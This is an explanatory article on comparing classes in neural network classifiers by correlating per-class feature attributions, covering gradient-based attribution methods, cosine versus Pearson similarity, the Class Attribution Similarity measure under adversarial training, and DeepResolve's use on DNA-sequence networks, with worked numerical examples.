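# Measuring shared features between classes by correlating feature attributions

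## What feature attribution measures and why classes are compared

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as automobile, truck or cat. Most are neural networks, and some of the quantities a network computes count towards several labels. A quantity that responds to wheels, for example, is evidence for both automobile and truck. Feature attribution methods measure how much each pixel or internal quantity contributed to the score of a given class. Correlating the attributions for two classes gives an estimate of how much the classes have in common inside the network. Biologists have also used this procedure on networks that process DNA sequences.

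### From a picture to a class score

It helps to cut the classifier in two. The feature extractor turns an input $x$ into a list of $n$ numbers $h_1, \dots, h_n$, each of them the activity of one unit in the penultimate layer. The classifier head is the single linear layer that follows. It has one row of weights for each class, and the score of class $c$ is a weighted sum of the activities:

$$z_c = \sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j\, w_{cj}$$

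This score is the logit of class $c$. Many networks add a constant to each logit; Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, leave it out, and since the constant belongs to no unit it plays no part in what follows. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

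To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the penultimate layer has only four units and each responds to one visible pattern (real units are rarely this selective). The input is a photograph of an automobile.

| Unit responds to | Activity | Weights (automobile, truck, cat) | Adds to automobile | Adds to truck | Adds to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheels | 1.5 | 1, 1, −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| low roof | 1 | 2, −1, 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
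| cargo box | 0 | −1, 2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pointed ears | 0 | −1, −1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | | | 3.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Softmax converts these logits into probabilities of about 95 per cent for automobile, 5 per cent for truck and under 1 per cent for cat. The wheel unit adds the same amount to the truck and automobile logits, so it separates both vehicles from the cat but not from each other. The roof unit separates automobile from truck.

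Attribution methods usually explain a class's logit rather than its probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the reason when they generated images to maximise a class. They noted that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. But a unit can contribute to the logits without affecting the probabilities. If it has the same weight for every class, it shifts all the logits by the same amount, and softmax cancels the shift. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, therefore propose subtracting the average of a unit's weights over all classes from each of its weights. In the example, the wheel weights of 1, 1 and −1 become 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. The two vehicles still share the unit after this correction because wheels distinguish them both from the third class.

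### Ways of attributing a score

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as one input element changes:

$$a_i^c = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass and displayed its absolute value as a saliency map. Pixels with higher values in the map need to change less to move the score by a given amount.

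Multiplying the gradient by the input itself gives a second method:

$$a_i^c = x_i\, \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product of gradient and input as a first-order approximation of what the output would lose if the input went to zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how this differs from the plain gradient with an investment example, in which final capital is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradient is about ten times larger for the second investment, which is the relevant figure for deciding where to put the next dollar. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000. Ancona and colleagues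 call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one. The distinction matters when comparing classes, because two classes can be equally sensitive to a unit that is rarely active.

Both methods depend on the gradient at one point, which can be zero although the input plainly matters. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, for example a black image, to the actual input:

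$$a_i^c = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate integrated gradients with the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$, both the gradient and gradient times input are zero. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property known as completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients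 Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they prove four characterisations of their own.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer produces a set of grids $A^k$, one for each channel, recording how active the channel is at each place in the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient over the $Z$ places in a grid to get one weight for each channel, and then add up the weighted grids:

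$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is a coarse heat map of the places that support class $c$. Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because they probably mark places that belong to other classes in the picture. Class activation mapping, an older technique from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), is the special case in which the network averages each grid and passes the averages directly to a linear head. The channel weights then equal the head's weights, up to a constant factor.

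At the penultimate layer none of this machinery is necessary. The logit is already a sum with one term for each unit, and each term, activity times weight, is that unit's contribution:

$$a_j^c = h_j\, w_{cj}$$

Wei and colleagues call the list of these terms the attribution vector. The columns of contributions in the table above are three such vectors. This split is exact, and it does not depend on the choice of contribution method. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients and the other contribution methods they compare all give the same answer on a linear model, and the head is linear. Its gradient with respect to unit $j$ is $w_{cj}$ everywhere, so averaging along a path from zero changes nothing, and multiplying by the activity returns the same term. The plain gradient differs because it gives only the row of weights, which is the same for every picture.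 The split is exact only for the head. The pixels produce the activity $h_j$ through the nonlinear part of the network, where the methods do disagree and can fail.

### Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation

Once each class has an attribution vector, a single number can express how alike two of them are. Cosine similarity divides the sum of the products of matching entries by the lengths of the two vectors:

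$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}$$

It is 1 when the vectors are proportional, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Pearson correlation is the same formula applied after subtracting from each vector its own mean, $\bar a$ or $\bar b$:

$$r(a, b) = \frac{\sum_j (a_j - \bar a)(b_j - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (b_j - \bar b)^2}}$$

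Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation both stay the same if one vector doubles in size, but they treat zeros differently, and their results can differ widely. The automobile photograph from earlier has the attribution vector (1.5, 2, 0, 0) for automobile. An invented truck photograph with wheels and a cargo box has the vector (1.5, 0, 2, 0) for truck. The vectors share one contributing unit, and their cosine similarity is 2.25/6.25, or 0.36, but their Pearson correlation is −0.25. Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's mean, here 0.875, which makes the zeros negative, so a unit that contributes to only one class counts as disagreement.

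If the layer has 512 units instead of four, and the 508 extra units contribute nothing to either class, the cosine stays at 0.36 while Pearson rises from −0.25 to 0.36, because the means are now close to zero. The choice between cosine and Pearson therefore hardly matters in a wide layer where few units contribute. It matters a great deal when most units contribute a little to every class, because adding the same positive amount to all entries pushes the cosine towards 1 and leaves Pearson unchanged. Cosine has the more natural zero for comparing which units two classes use, since an entry of zero means no contribution.

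Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation are both in use. Wei and colleagues compute the cosine for every pair of classes, arrange the values in an attribution correlation matrix and sum its positive off-diagonal entries to get the Class Attribution Similarity (CAS). *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* (Liu, Zeng and Gifford, 2019) uses Pearson correlation on importance scores after removing the negative values.

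### Why anyone asks about sharing

Work on features shared between classes predates the deep networks that researchers now study. *Sharing features for multiclass object detection* (Torralba, Murphy and Freeman, 2004) and its fuller journal version, *Sharing visual features for multiclass and multiview object detection* (2007), describe a way to detect many kinds of object without building a separate detector for each. The algorithm added one simple test at a time and chose which classes would use it. With 21 object classes, the number of features needed for a given accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of classes, whereas for separately trained detectors it grew in proportion to the number of classes. Joint training favoured generic edges over fragments of particular objects, and the generic features generalised better from few examples. Torralba and colleagues also measured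 the similarity of two classes by counting the features they shared and normalising by how many each used, which is in effect a cosine between lists of zeros and ones. They could do this because the algorithm recorded which classes used each feature. An ordinary neural network has no such record, but attribution is a way of reconstructing one.

In that work, shared features help the network generalise, but they can also lead it to confuse classes. On a photograph of an automobile, for example, the wheel unit in the table raises the truck logit by 1.5. Wei and colleagues base their account of robustness on the tension between these two effects. They study adversarial training, in which the training inputs carry small alterations chosen to make the network err. A feature common to automobiles and trucks still helps to separate automobiles from the other eight classes in their data, so a network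 that loses it should be easier to fool. However, the standard training label assigns all its weight to the true class, so any feature that also raises another class's logit adds to the training loss. They therefore hypothesise that prolonged training removes such features. To test this, they devised a measure of how much the classes share features at each stage of training.

Biologists have a different reason to compare classes. The networks that Liu and colleagues examine predict many properties of a stretch of DNA from its sequence, including which proteins bind to it, and each property is a class. If two classes depend on the same short sequence patterns, they may share a biological mechanism. The correlation cannot prove this, but it can suggest what to test in the laboratory. Liu and colleagues also object to the older practice of comparing rows of the classifier head. They argue that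 features in the last layer tend to be specific to one class, so this comparison can miss features that classes share in earlier layers, especially when the two labels rarely occur together in the data.

### Three claims about sharing

The statement that two classes share a feature can mean any of these:

- Shared activation: inputs from both classes activate the same units.
- Shared contribution: the logits of both classes draw on the same units.
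- Shared reliance: the network relies on the same input pattern for both classes, so that removing the pattern from the input would lower both scores.

A unit can be active for two classes without contributing to both in the same way. Suppose a unit responds to asphalt and is equally active on photographs of automobiles and trucks, but the head gives it a weight of 1 for automobile and −1 for truck. Comparing activations would count the unit as common to both classes, but its entries in the two attribution vectors have opposite signs, which lowers their cosine similarity. At the penultimate layer, a shared contribution requires activity in both classes, provided that each class's vector is computed from that class's own pictures, because an inactive unit contributes nothing.

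Inferring shared reliance from shared contribution can produce both false positives and false negatives. A unit that responds to round shapes in general may be activated by wheels in automobile photographs and by the end of the tank in photographs of tanker trucks. The head receives the same number either way, so the attribution vectors agree even though the patterns in the pictures differ. Alternatively, the network may have one unit for small wheels, with weight only for automobile, and another for large wheels, with weight only for truck. The vectors then have no wheel unit in common, so the correlation does not detect the shared reliance on wheels, even though painting them out would lower both scores.

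Correlating attribution vectors over units gives direct evidence only of shared contribution. Shared activation can be measured from the units' activities alone, without the head. Establishing shared reliance requires altering the pattern in the input and checking that both classes' scores fall.

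## Computing the correlation matrix between classes

Wei and colleagues measure shared contribution at the penultimate layer. They average each class's attribution vectors over its own test images, then compute the cosine similarity between every pair of averages. The calculation requires a trained network and a labelled test set, and studying robustness also requires an attack to alter the images.

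### From test pictures to a matrix

Suppose the network has $K$ classes and $n$ units in the penultimate layer. Write $g(x)$ for the list of the units' activities on picture $x$, $W[i]$ for the head's row of weights for class $i$, and $A_i(x)$ for the attribution vector, which is the product of the two lists, entry by entry. Averaging $A_i(x)$ over the test pictures of class $i$ gives one vector $A_i$ for the class. With $C[i,j]$ for the cosine between $A_i$ and $A_j$, the formula for CAS is:

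$$\mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i \neq j} \max\big(C[i,j],\, 0\big)$$

In pseudocode:

```
input: feature extractor g
       head weights W (K rows, n columns)
       test pictures, grouped by class
       attack (only if robustness is the question)

for each class i:
    total = n zeros
    for each test picture x of class i:
        if there is an attack:
            x = attack(x, label i)
        total = total + g(x) * W[i]      # entry by entry
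    A[i] = total / (number of test pictures of class i)

for each pair of classes i, j:
    C[i, j] = dot(A[i], A[j]) / (length(A[i]) * length(A[j]))

CAS = sum of max(C[i, j], 0) over all i, j with i different from j
```

Wei and colleagues alter the test pictures because they want to count only features that still work under attack. The usual attack is projected gradient descent, which changes a picture in small steps:

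$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\ \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Each step moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss $\ell$ for the true label $y$, and $\Pi$ then brings the picture back to within $\epsilon$ of the original. Most of Wei and colleagues' experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes (four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal). The common bound there is $\epsilon = 8/255$, so a pixel value can change by at most about 3 per cent of its range. In training, they take ten steps of $\epsilon/4$. Anyone who repeats the measurement has to choose these settings for the test pictures as well, and should report them. Wei and colleagues refer readers to their published code for further implementation details.

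The average for a class covers all altered test pictures, including those the network misclassifies. The best CIFAR-10 network that Wei and colleagues trained at this bound had a robust accuracy of 47.8 per cent, so it probably misclassified about half of the pictures used in its averages. They use unaltered pictures for networks trained without an attack, because such networks have almost no robust accuracy. This is sensible for each network alone, but when one CAS comes from altered pictures and another from unaltered ones, part of the difference may be due to the pictures.

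### What the entries add up to

The entries of $A_i(x)$ add up to the logit of class $i$, minus the constant if the head has one. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Yang, 2026) gets the same entries by defining a weight's contribution as the amount by which a logit changes when that weight is set to zero. For a weight in the head, this is the weight times the activity of its unit. An entry of 2 for wheels in the automobile vector therefore means that setting this weight to zero would lower the automobile logit by 2. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) had already used this split for rectified units, whose activity is never negative, so each nonzero entry has the same sign as its weight.

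This sum is also a test of the code. The entries of $A_i$ should add up to the average logit of class $i$ on the same images, minus the constant. If they don't, there is an error, most likely an activation recorded at the wrong point in the network.

A second consequence follows from the fact that every picture of a class meets the same row of weights. The row can come out of the average:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{x} g(x) \odot W[i] = \bar g_i \odot W[i]$$

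$N_i$ is the number of pictures, $\bar g_i$ is the list of mean activities for class $i$, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The matrix thus depends on $K$ lists of means and the head. With ten classes and 512 units, that is 5,120 means and 5,120 weights, however many pictures are used. The means are worth saving because one can then try Pearson correlation or another treatment of signs without running the network again.

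Averaging over a class discards all variation within it. For example, a wheel unit with an activity of 2 on every automobile gives the same entry as one with an activity of 4 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Comparing individual pictures avoids this but has other difficulties. Pictures that produce large activities also count for more in the mean, because the calculation normalizes vector length only after averaging.

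Row $i$ is applied only to pictures of class $i$. The automobile vector therefore does not use the truck weights, even though those weights determine how high the network scores "truck" on automobile pictures. The matrix compares what supports "automobile" on automobile pictures with what supports "truck" on truck pictures.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers for a head with three classes and four units, which respond to wheels, a cargo box, a curved roof and fur. Each cell is the unit's mean activity on pictures of the class, multiplied by the unit's weight for that class.

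| Unit | Automobile | Truck | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheels | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 × −1 = 0 |
| cargo box | 0 × −1 = 0 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 0 × −1 = 0 |
| curved roof | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 0 × −1 = 0 | 0.5 × −1 = −0.5 |
| fur | 0 × −1 = 0 | 0 × −1 = 0 | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 |
| Sum (mean logit) | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The automobile vector is (2, 0, 3, 0) and the truck vector is (2, 3, 0, 0). Only the wheel unit contributes to both, so the sum of products is 4. Both vectors have length $\sqrt{13}$, so their cosine is 4/13, or 0.31. The roof unit responds weakly to cats, perhaps to their arched backs, and counts against "cat". The product of its automobile and cat entries is −1.5, so the cosine between those two classes is −1.5/16.3, or −0.09. Truck and cat have no contributing unit in common, so their cosine is 0.

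| | Automobile | Truck | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 1 | 0.31 | −0.09 |
| Truck | 0.31 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | −0.09 | 0 | 1 |

The positive entries off the diagonal are the two copies of the automobile–truck cosine, and CAS is 0.62.

One could have compared the classes by their mean activities alone, or by their rows of weights alone. On the same numbers, the three comparisons disagree:

| Pair | Cosine of mean activities | Cosine of weight rows | Cosine of attribution vectors |
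|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile, truck | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.31 |
| Automobile, cat | 0.12 | −0.57 | −0.09 |
| Truck, cat | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The weight rows for automobiles and trucks look slightly opposed because the head uses the cargo box and the roof to tell them apart, giving each of these units weights of opposite sign for the two classes. But automobiles do not activate the cargo unit and trucks do not activate the roof unit, so the attribution vectors lose this opposition and keep the wheels as a shared feature.

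Another advantage of attribution vectors over activities and weight rows is that their cosines don't depend on how the network divides a contribution between activity and weight. This division has no effect on the network's answers. Suppose a second network is identical to this one except that its wheel unit is half as active and has twice the weight in every row. Its logits are the same on every picture, and the automobile–truck cosine of its attribution vectors is still 0.31. But the cosine of the activities falls from 0.50 to 0.20, and the cosine of the weight rows rises from −0.19 to 0.24.

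Suppose that, in this example, an attack shifts the network's mean activities for automobiles and trucks toward each other until both are (2, 1, 1, 0). The automobile vector becomes (2, −1, 1.5, 0) and the truck vector (2, 1.5, −1, 0). Their cosine drops from 0.31 to 0.14 because the cargo and roof units now each count for one class and against the other, even though the network has not changed and its mean activities for the two classes are identical. A stronger attack can therefore lower the measured similarity by itself, so two networks should face the same attack before their matrices are compared.

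### Large contributions dominate the cosine

A cosine of 0.31 does not mean that the classes share 31 per cent of their units or logits. In the example, three units contribute to at least one of the vehicles, and the only one that contributes to both supplies 2 of the 5 points in each logit. The cosine squares contributions before adding them, so large ones count disproportionately.

Two invented cases show that the same cosine can occur when classes share very different fractions of their logits. In the first, two classes share one unit that contributes 3 to each logit, and each class also has nine units of its own that contribute 1 each. In the second, the classes share nine units that contribute 1 each to both logits, and each class has one unit of its own that contributes 3. Every logit is 12, and the cosine is 9/18, or 0.5, in both cases, but the shared units supply a quarter of each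 logit in the first case and three quarters in the second.

Real networks may be close to such cases. Xu and Yang examined the contributions in a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, after ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and found that a small number of weights dominated its predictions. If that holds for the network under study, the cosine between two classes mostly reflects whether a few large contributions fall on the same units. Printing the ten largest products $A_i[k]\,A_j[k]$ for a pair of classes quickly shows which units contribute most to the cosine.

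### Putting CAS on a common scale

CAS counts each pair of classes twice, because the matrix is symmetric. It has $K(K-1)$ terms, none of which can exceed 1, so its maximum is 6 for three classes, 90 for ten and 9,900 for a hundred. Dividing by this maximum gives the mean positive cosine, that is, the average off-diagonal entry after setting negative entries to zero:

$$\bar C^{+} = \frac{\mathrm{CAS}}{K(K-1)}$$

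In the example, the mean positive cosine is 0.62/6, or about 0.10. Wei and colleagues report a CAS of 25.6 for their best network on CIFAR-10 at the usual bound, which is a mean of 0.28. The same mean on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, would give a CAS of about 2,800, so undivided totals from the two datasets should not be compared directly.

The mean corrects for the number of pairs, but it still depends on which classes are in the list. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into twenty groups of five. If the cosine were 1 within every group and 0 elsewhere, each class would match four of the 99 others, and the mean would be only 0.04. If CIFAR-10 were split into vehicles and animals in the same way, the mean would be 0.47. Dividing CAS by $K$ alone gives the total similarity that an average class has with all the others, which is 4 for CIFAR-100 and 4.2 for CIFAR-10 in these idealised cases. This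 total is easier to interpret when most pairs in a long list are unrelated. For the CAS of 25.6, it is 2.56.

Even unrelated classes should be expected to have a CAS above zero. Wei and colleagues drop the negative entries, so chance deviations no longer cancel. They do this because they are interested only in positive correlations and because the negative entries in their matrices are small. Cosines between vectors of 512 independent random entries, positive as often as negative, scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.044. Over the 90 entries of a ten-class matrix, the positive cosines add up to roughly 1.6. Contributions in a real network are not random in this way, so 1.6 is only a rough guide, but a difference of one or two points in CAS needs checking against repeated training runs before it can be interpreted.

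### Why the full matrix should accompany CAS

Very different matrices can have the same total. CAS would be about 25.6 if all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes had a cosine of about 0.28, if thirteen pairs had cosines close to 1 and the rest had cosines of 0, or if the cosine were 0.61 between any two vehicles or any two animals and 0 between a vehicle and an animal. A unit that contributes a little to every class could produce the first pattern. The third would suggest that the network has one set of features for vehicles and another for animals.

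In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) computed a matrix of cosine similarities between classes from a network's weights alone. They removed the activation functions and batch normalisation and replaced max pooling with average pooling, which made the network linear from pixels to logits. The gradient of each logit is then the same for every input, so each class has one fixed vector of pixel weights. In adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, the cosines between these vectors were close to 1 within the vehicles and within the animals, and close to −1 between the two groups.

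A network stripped in this way may not resemble the original. Bai and colleagues argue that stripping should preserve the directions of the class vectors, and they also trained a plain linear classifier, which needs no stripping. After adversarial training, its matrix showed the grouping too, though it classified only 29 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. Bai and colleagues' matrix doesn't measure shared contribution, because it doesn't use activities, but it is a good test of the CAS formula. An idealised version, with entries of exactly 1 and −1, has 42 positive entries off the diagonal and 48 negative ones. Its CAS is 42, the same as if all 90 entries were about 0.47. The CAS therefore doesn't reflect the opposition between vehicles and animals, which is half of what Bai and colleagues found.

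Wei and colleagues print the matrix beside the CAS, and in some comparisons between two stages of training they also print the entry-by-entry difference. The difference is useful because similarity can shift from one pair of classes to another without changing the total.

The colour scale and the order of the classes both affect what a reader sees in the matrix. The colour scales in Wei and colleagues' figures run from 0 to 0.5 for ordinary training, from 0 to 1 for a vision transformer and from −0.75 to 0.75 for CIFAR-100, so the same shade stands for different cosines in different figures. CIFAR-10 lists airplane and automobile first and ship and truck last, which splits the vehicle block across the four corners of the matrix. Putting the vehicles next to each other makes the block easy to see. A matrix of ten classes has room to print the cosines in the cells, and for a hundred classes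 a list of the closest pairs can serve the same purpose.

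## Choosing the layer, the sign rule and the way of averaging

Wei and colleagues work at the penultimate layer, keep the sign of each contribution, and average over images before comparing classes. Other choices are possible at each step, and they can turn a positive similarity negative or make it disappear.

### Dropping negative contributions before or after correlating

Liu and colleagues built a method called DeepResolve, which differs from CAS at almost every step. It needs no input data. For a chosen intermediate layer, it looks for the pattern of activity $H$ that most favours class $c$:

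$$H_c = \arg\max_H\; S_c(H) - \lambda \lVert H \rVert^2$$

$S_c$ is the logit of the class, and the second term stops the activities from growing without limit. The search uses gradient ascent, starting from random values and repeatedly moving them in the direction that raises the objective. In a convolutional layer, $H$ has a value for every channel at every position along the DNA sequence, and averaging over positions gives one importance value per channel. Real activities in these networks usually cannot fall below zero, but Liu and colleagues allow negative values in $H$ so that a channel that counts against the class can be told apart from one that has no effect.

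Liu and colleagues repeat the search from several random starts because a network may recognise a class by more than one combination of patterns. In one test, a sequence belonged to the class if it contained a certain motif (a short DNA pattern) and exactly one of two others. The channels for the two alternatives took opposite signs in different runs, so a plain average would have hidden their importance. DeepResolve therefore averages only the positive values of a channel whose sign is inconsistent, and all the values of other channels. It gives more weight to runs that reached a higher class score. To compare classes, they set the remaining negative entries in each class's averaged importance vector to zero and compute Pearson correlations between the vectors.

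They tested this sign rule on artificial DNA sequences from four classes:

| Class | Motifs in its sequences |
|---|---|
| 1 | GATA, CAGATG |
| 2 | TCAT, CAGATG |
| 3 | GATA, TCAT |
| 4 | CGCTTG |

Any two of the first three classes share one motif, and class 4 shares none. Every sequence has a single label, so the labels don't show the overlap. The network had one convolutional layer with 32 channels and classified the sequences well. Liu and colleagues compared four matrices, computed from the labels, the last-layer weights, the signed importance vectors and the non-negative importance vectors. Only the non-negative vectors gave the first three classes high similarity to one another and low similarity to class 4. The last-layer weights made class 3 look strongly opposed to both class 1 and class 2.

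The reason is that the network also learns by elimination. TCAT is never deliberately placed in class 1, so it is evidence against class 1, and GATA is evidence against class 2 in the same way. Suppose that four of the 32 channels each detect one motif, with importance 1 for the classes that contain it and −1 for the others, and that the other 28 have importance 0. In the order GATA, CAGATG, TCAT, CGCTTG, class 1 has the values (1, 1, −1, −1) and class 2 has (−1, 1, 1, −1). They agree on two motifs and disagree on two, so their correlation is 0. Setting the negative entries to zero raises it to 0.47. The same change raises the correlation between classes 1 and 4 from −0.51 to −0.05.

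This was a favourable test, since the designers knew the motifs and a shallow network can devote a channel to each. Liu and colleagues then turned to DeepSEA, a network that predicts 919 properties of a 1,000-base DNA sequence, including protein binding, chemical marks on the DNA's packaging and the accessibility of the DNA, in many types of cell. They used the 480 channels that feed the third convolutional layer, each of which responds to a stretch of 51 bases. Clustering the 919 classes by their correlations put the proteins SMC3 and RAD21 in one cluster, c-Fos and JunD in another, and KAP1 and ZNF263 in a third. Biologists already knew that the proteins in each pair work together. Correlations between the labels also revealed the first pair but missed the other two. These successes, found by checking clusters against the literature, make the matrix a plausible source of hypotheses, but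 they don't show how often it links unrelated classes.

About 15 per cent of the DeepSEA correlations were below zero. Because the vectors are non-negative, a negative correlation means only that the two classes tend to use different channels, not that a channel supports one class and opposes the other. Detecting opposition requires the signed vectors, and Liu and colleagues subtract one signed vector from another to find features that separate two classes.

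Dropping negative entries can also discard real evidence. A channel may become less active when a motif is present, in which case its negative importance is evidence for the class. Liu and colleagues looked for signs of this in 422 networks, each trained to recognise the binding sites of one protein, and found that the filters' positive weights carried more information than their negative ones. They concluded that such channels are infrequent. But those networks have one convolutional layer each, while DeepSEA, the network for which they computed the large matrix, has three, so the result is weaker evidence about DeepSEA.

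The sign rule does not depend on gradient ascent. In the same 422 networks, Liu and colleagues also averaged ordinary attributions over real sequences at the intermediate layer, and counted how often the top-ranked channel matched the protein's known motif. It matched in 407 networks for DeepResolve, 393 for gradient times activity, and 418 for DeepLIFT, which compares each activity with its value on a reference sequence. DeepResolve, which searches without data, can also assign importance to channels that real inputs seldom activate. Of the 1,688 filters it ranked in the top quarter, 67 had low activity on real sequences and matched no known motif. The corresponding number for DeepLIFT was 12. Someone who has a suitable dataset can therefore average attributions over it and then drop the negative entries.

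CAS also drops negative values, but only after computing the cosines, and this order affects the result. The two attacked vehicles from the worked example have attribution vectors (2, −1, 1.5, 0) and (2, 1.5, −1, 0). Their cosine is 0.14, but it would be 0.64 if the negative entries were set to zero first. If the wheel unit contributes 1 to each class instead of 2, the cosine falls to −0.47, which CAS counts as zero even though both classes still use the wheel unit. Setting the negative entries to zero first gives 0.31.

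A unit that counts against both classes raises the ordinary cosine, because the product of two negative entries is positive. This happens even if the classes share no supporting evidence. It is a particular concern with attacked pictures, since an attack tends to increase the activities that count against the true class. Once the class vectors exist, computing the matrix under both sign rules takes almost no extra time. If the two results differ greatly, the negative entries are worth inspecting.

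With a softmax output, one should subtract each unit's mean weight across the classes before applying a sign rule, because the subtraction can reverse a sign. A unit with a weight of 0.5 for automobile and truck and 1 for the other eight CIFAR-10 classes appears to support both vehicles, but subtracting its mean weight of 0.9 changes their weights to −0.4. The networks in Liu and colleagues' class comparisons convert each output to a probability separately, so zero is already a meaningful boundary for those networks.

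### Choosing a layer

The penultimate layer gives exact contributions, but by then the network has almost finished separating the classes. Liu and colleagues found that their similarity matrix became denser as they moved towards the input, since classes are more likely to share simple patterns than complex ones. They recommend a layer whose channels respond to patterns of the size being studied, in their case motifs, but not one far from the output, because each additional nonlinear layer between it and the output made the importance values less stable.

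Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *SUMMIT*, examined classes at nine layers of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each picture, they recorded the most active channels in a layer until these accounted for 3 per cent of the total activity. They then counted how many of a class's pictures had each channel recorded, and compared classes by the cosine similarity of these vectors of counts.

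The nearest neighbours of the class "horsecart" changed greatly between layers. They were machines such as the harvester, thresher and snowplow in the early layers, animals such as the bison, wild boar and ox in the middle layers, and machines again at the last convolutional layer. Black bears and brown bears shared many channels in a middle layer, but later layers had separate channels for black and brown fur.

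A statement that two classes are similar therefore needs to name the layer. "Horsecart" is an extreme case, because Hohman and colleagues noticed it for being among the classes that moved most. Their vectors also record activity, so they are evidence only of shared activation. Counting active channels also makes all classes look more alike if the count includes channels that are highly active whatever the picture shows. Hohman and colleagues found five such channels in the two earliest of the nine layers, including one that responded to the edge of the image. They removed these channels and recomputed everything.

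Gradient times input can measure shared contribution at an earlier layer too, if one applies it to the activities and adds up the positions in each channel's grid:

$$a_k^c = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k\, \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

This reduces the influence of the image-edge channel if changing its activity hardly affects the logit. Unlike at the last layer, however, the contributions need not add up to the logit. The gradient also differs from picture to picture, so one can no longer save the mean activities and multiply them by the weights afterwards.

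Summing is one of several ways to combine the values at different positions. Hohman and colleagues take the largest value in the grid because they want to know how strongly a pattern appears anywhere in the picture, and an average would weaken a pattern that fills only a small part of it. A sum suits contributions better because every position can affect the score, but it tends to give a texture that covers the whole picture more weight than a single wheel.

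### Comparing classes by their weights alone

Weights are the same for every picture, so comparing them involves no sampling error. In the artificial DNA test, the last-layer weights made similar classes look opposed. But Bai and colleagues found nearly parallel vectors for similar classes when they linearised adversarially trained networks.

The two findings are compatible. In a linearised network the feature extractor is a matrix $V$, and the pixel vector of class $c$ is $V^\top w_c$, where $w_c$ is the class's row in the head. The sum of products for two classes is then

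$$(V^\top w_i)\cdot(V^\top w_j) = w_i^\top (V V^\top)\, w_j$$

The matrix $V V^\top$ measures how much the pixel patterns of different units overlap. Two classes that use different units can therefore have a high cosine if those units respond to similar pixels, but comparing the rows of the head ignores this overlap.

However, the linearised network shows only coarse structure. If all the vehicle vectors pointed in exactly one direction and all the animal vectors in the opposite one, the network would have a single scale from vehicle to animal and could not recognise a cat by any feature that dogs lack. The real cosines are only close to 1 and −1, so some finer detail survives, but the matrix mostly reflects the division between vehicles and animals.

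Bai and colleagues also looked for the same division in the original network. They measured the distances between the average activities of the classes. The averages for the vehicle classes were closer together in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones, and so were the averages for the animal classes. They also recorded which wrong answers attacks produced. In an adversarially trained network, attacks often changed the answer from one animal to another but almost never from a vehicle to an animal. Both results agree with the earlier division, so it is unlikely that the linearisation created the two groups. This agreement does not show that the classes in a group use the same features, because none of the three comparisons measures contributions on real pictures.

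### Averaging over pictures before or after comparing

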